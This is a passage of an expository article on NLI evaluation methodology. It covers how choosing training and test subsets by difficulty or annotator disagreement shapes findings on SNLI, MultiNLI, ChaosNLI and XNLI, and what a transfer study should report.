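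Cosma and colleagues sorted SNLI's training pairs in the same way, trained RoBERTa on different groups and tested it on a stress test built from MultiNLI. RoBERTa scored 70.9% when trained on the ambiguous third of the data, about the same as when trained on the whole corpus (70.4%). It scored 62.5% when trained on the easy half and 31.8%, no better than guessing, when trained on the hard group of about 70,000 pairs. The choice of training pairs can matter much more than their number, at least when they are picked by difficulty. Random samples of 10,000 will differ far less in their mix of easy, ambiguous and hard pairs.

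### When the choice of test pairs makes the finding

Researchers often study only part of a test set, and how they choose that part can produce the result. ChaosNLI collected 100 new labels for each of about 3,100 SNLI and MultiNLI pairs. It included only pairs on which exactly three of the original five annotators had agreed, about 15% of each development set.

Using ChaosNLI, Haram Choi found that people disagree more when the hypothesis contains logical words like "no" and "only". In an ordinary sentence, which Choi calls upward, you can replace a word with a broader one, so "a dog is running" implies that an animal is running. Words like "no" and "only" block that step, since "no dog is running" doesn't imply that no animal is. The difference in disagreement had a Cliff's delta of 0.284, which is the chance that a random pair with these words shows more disagreement than a random pair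 from the other group, minus the chance that it shows less. A delta of 0 means no tendency either way.

Choi (2026), in *Selection Shapes the Boundary*, then repeated the analysis on the full development sets, about 10,000 pairs from SNLI and 20,000 from MultiNLI. The prediction was that the pairs with these words would again show less agreement. It failed in all seven comparisons:

| Development set | Hypotheses with such words | Cliff's delta (positive = more agreement) | 95% interval |
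|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 551 of 9,986 | +0.032 | −0.011 to +0.075 |
| MultiNLI matched | 3,329 of 10,000 | +0.045 | +0.024 to +0.066 |
| MultiNLI mismatched | 3,402 of 9,946 | +0.059 | +0.038 to +0.079 |

The effect changed sign, but this should not be called a reversal. Before the analysis, Choi set 0.10 as the smallest effect that would matter, and none of the intervals reaches it. Choi sensibly interprets the result to mean that the effect probably exists only among pairs that people already found contentious.

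Two points weaken the evidence. Choi recorded the plan before the analysis in a private project log, not a public registry, so readers have to take the date on trust. More importantly, the first study measured disagreement by the spread of 100 labels, and the second by how many of five people agreed. The second measure can't be applied to ChaosNLI because every pair there has the same value, three out of five. A coarser measure would normally shrink an effect without changing its sign, so it could explain only part of the difference.

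The same risk applies to any subset that researchers choose by difficulty or disagreement. For example, errors from a subset of hard pairs could make one type of contradiction look like a major weakness even though the model handles it well across the whole corpus.

### What a report on SNLI-to-XNLI transfer should include

A reader who wants to know whether narrow training data caused a low XNLI score needs more than the score. The abstract that Pucknat and colleagues published in 2021 describes the design of their study, and most of the following items are absent from it:

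| What to report | Why it matters | The 2021 abstract |
|---|---|---|
| Number of labels and the score of a constant answer | 86.5% is excellent with three labels and ordinary with two | names contradiction detection, gives no number |
| Accuracy of every model on every test set | a drop needs both ends | names two test sets, gives no scores |
| A second training corpus, the same size as the first | separates transfer loss from a harder test | SNLI only |
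| Several samples of training pairs | separates corpus from luck of the draw | not mentioned |
| Several seeds | separates model type from luck in training | not mentioned |
| Bootstrap interval over premises | shows how precise the test is | not mentioned |
| Errors by label, genre and contradiction type | shows whether errors fall where coverage is missing | not mentioned |

Abstracts rarely have room for random seeds and confidence intervals, so their absence there means little. The study's use of a single training corpus is a more serious problem because it is part of the design, and the claim about topics and contradiction types concerns models trained on other corpora.

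Noise is unlikely to explain the whole drop. If 86.5% is the two-way XNLI score, the estimated drop from SNLI is nearly ten points, while the choice of test examples makes the score uncertain by about a point and the random seed probably adds less than that. By the earlier estimate, training on captions might explain between zero and about four points of the drop. With one run on one sample, an effect of that size would be hard to distinguish from chance.

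The missing comparison would need only eight fine-tuning runs. With a standard deviation of one point, four samples of 10,000 pairs from translated SNLI and four from translated MultiNLI would be enough to detect a two-point difference on German XNLI. Stacey and colleagues paid about five dollars for each of their runs with GPT-4o-mini.
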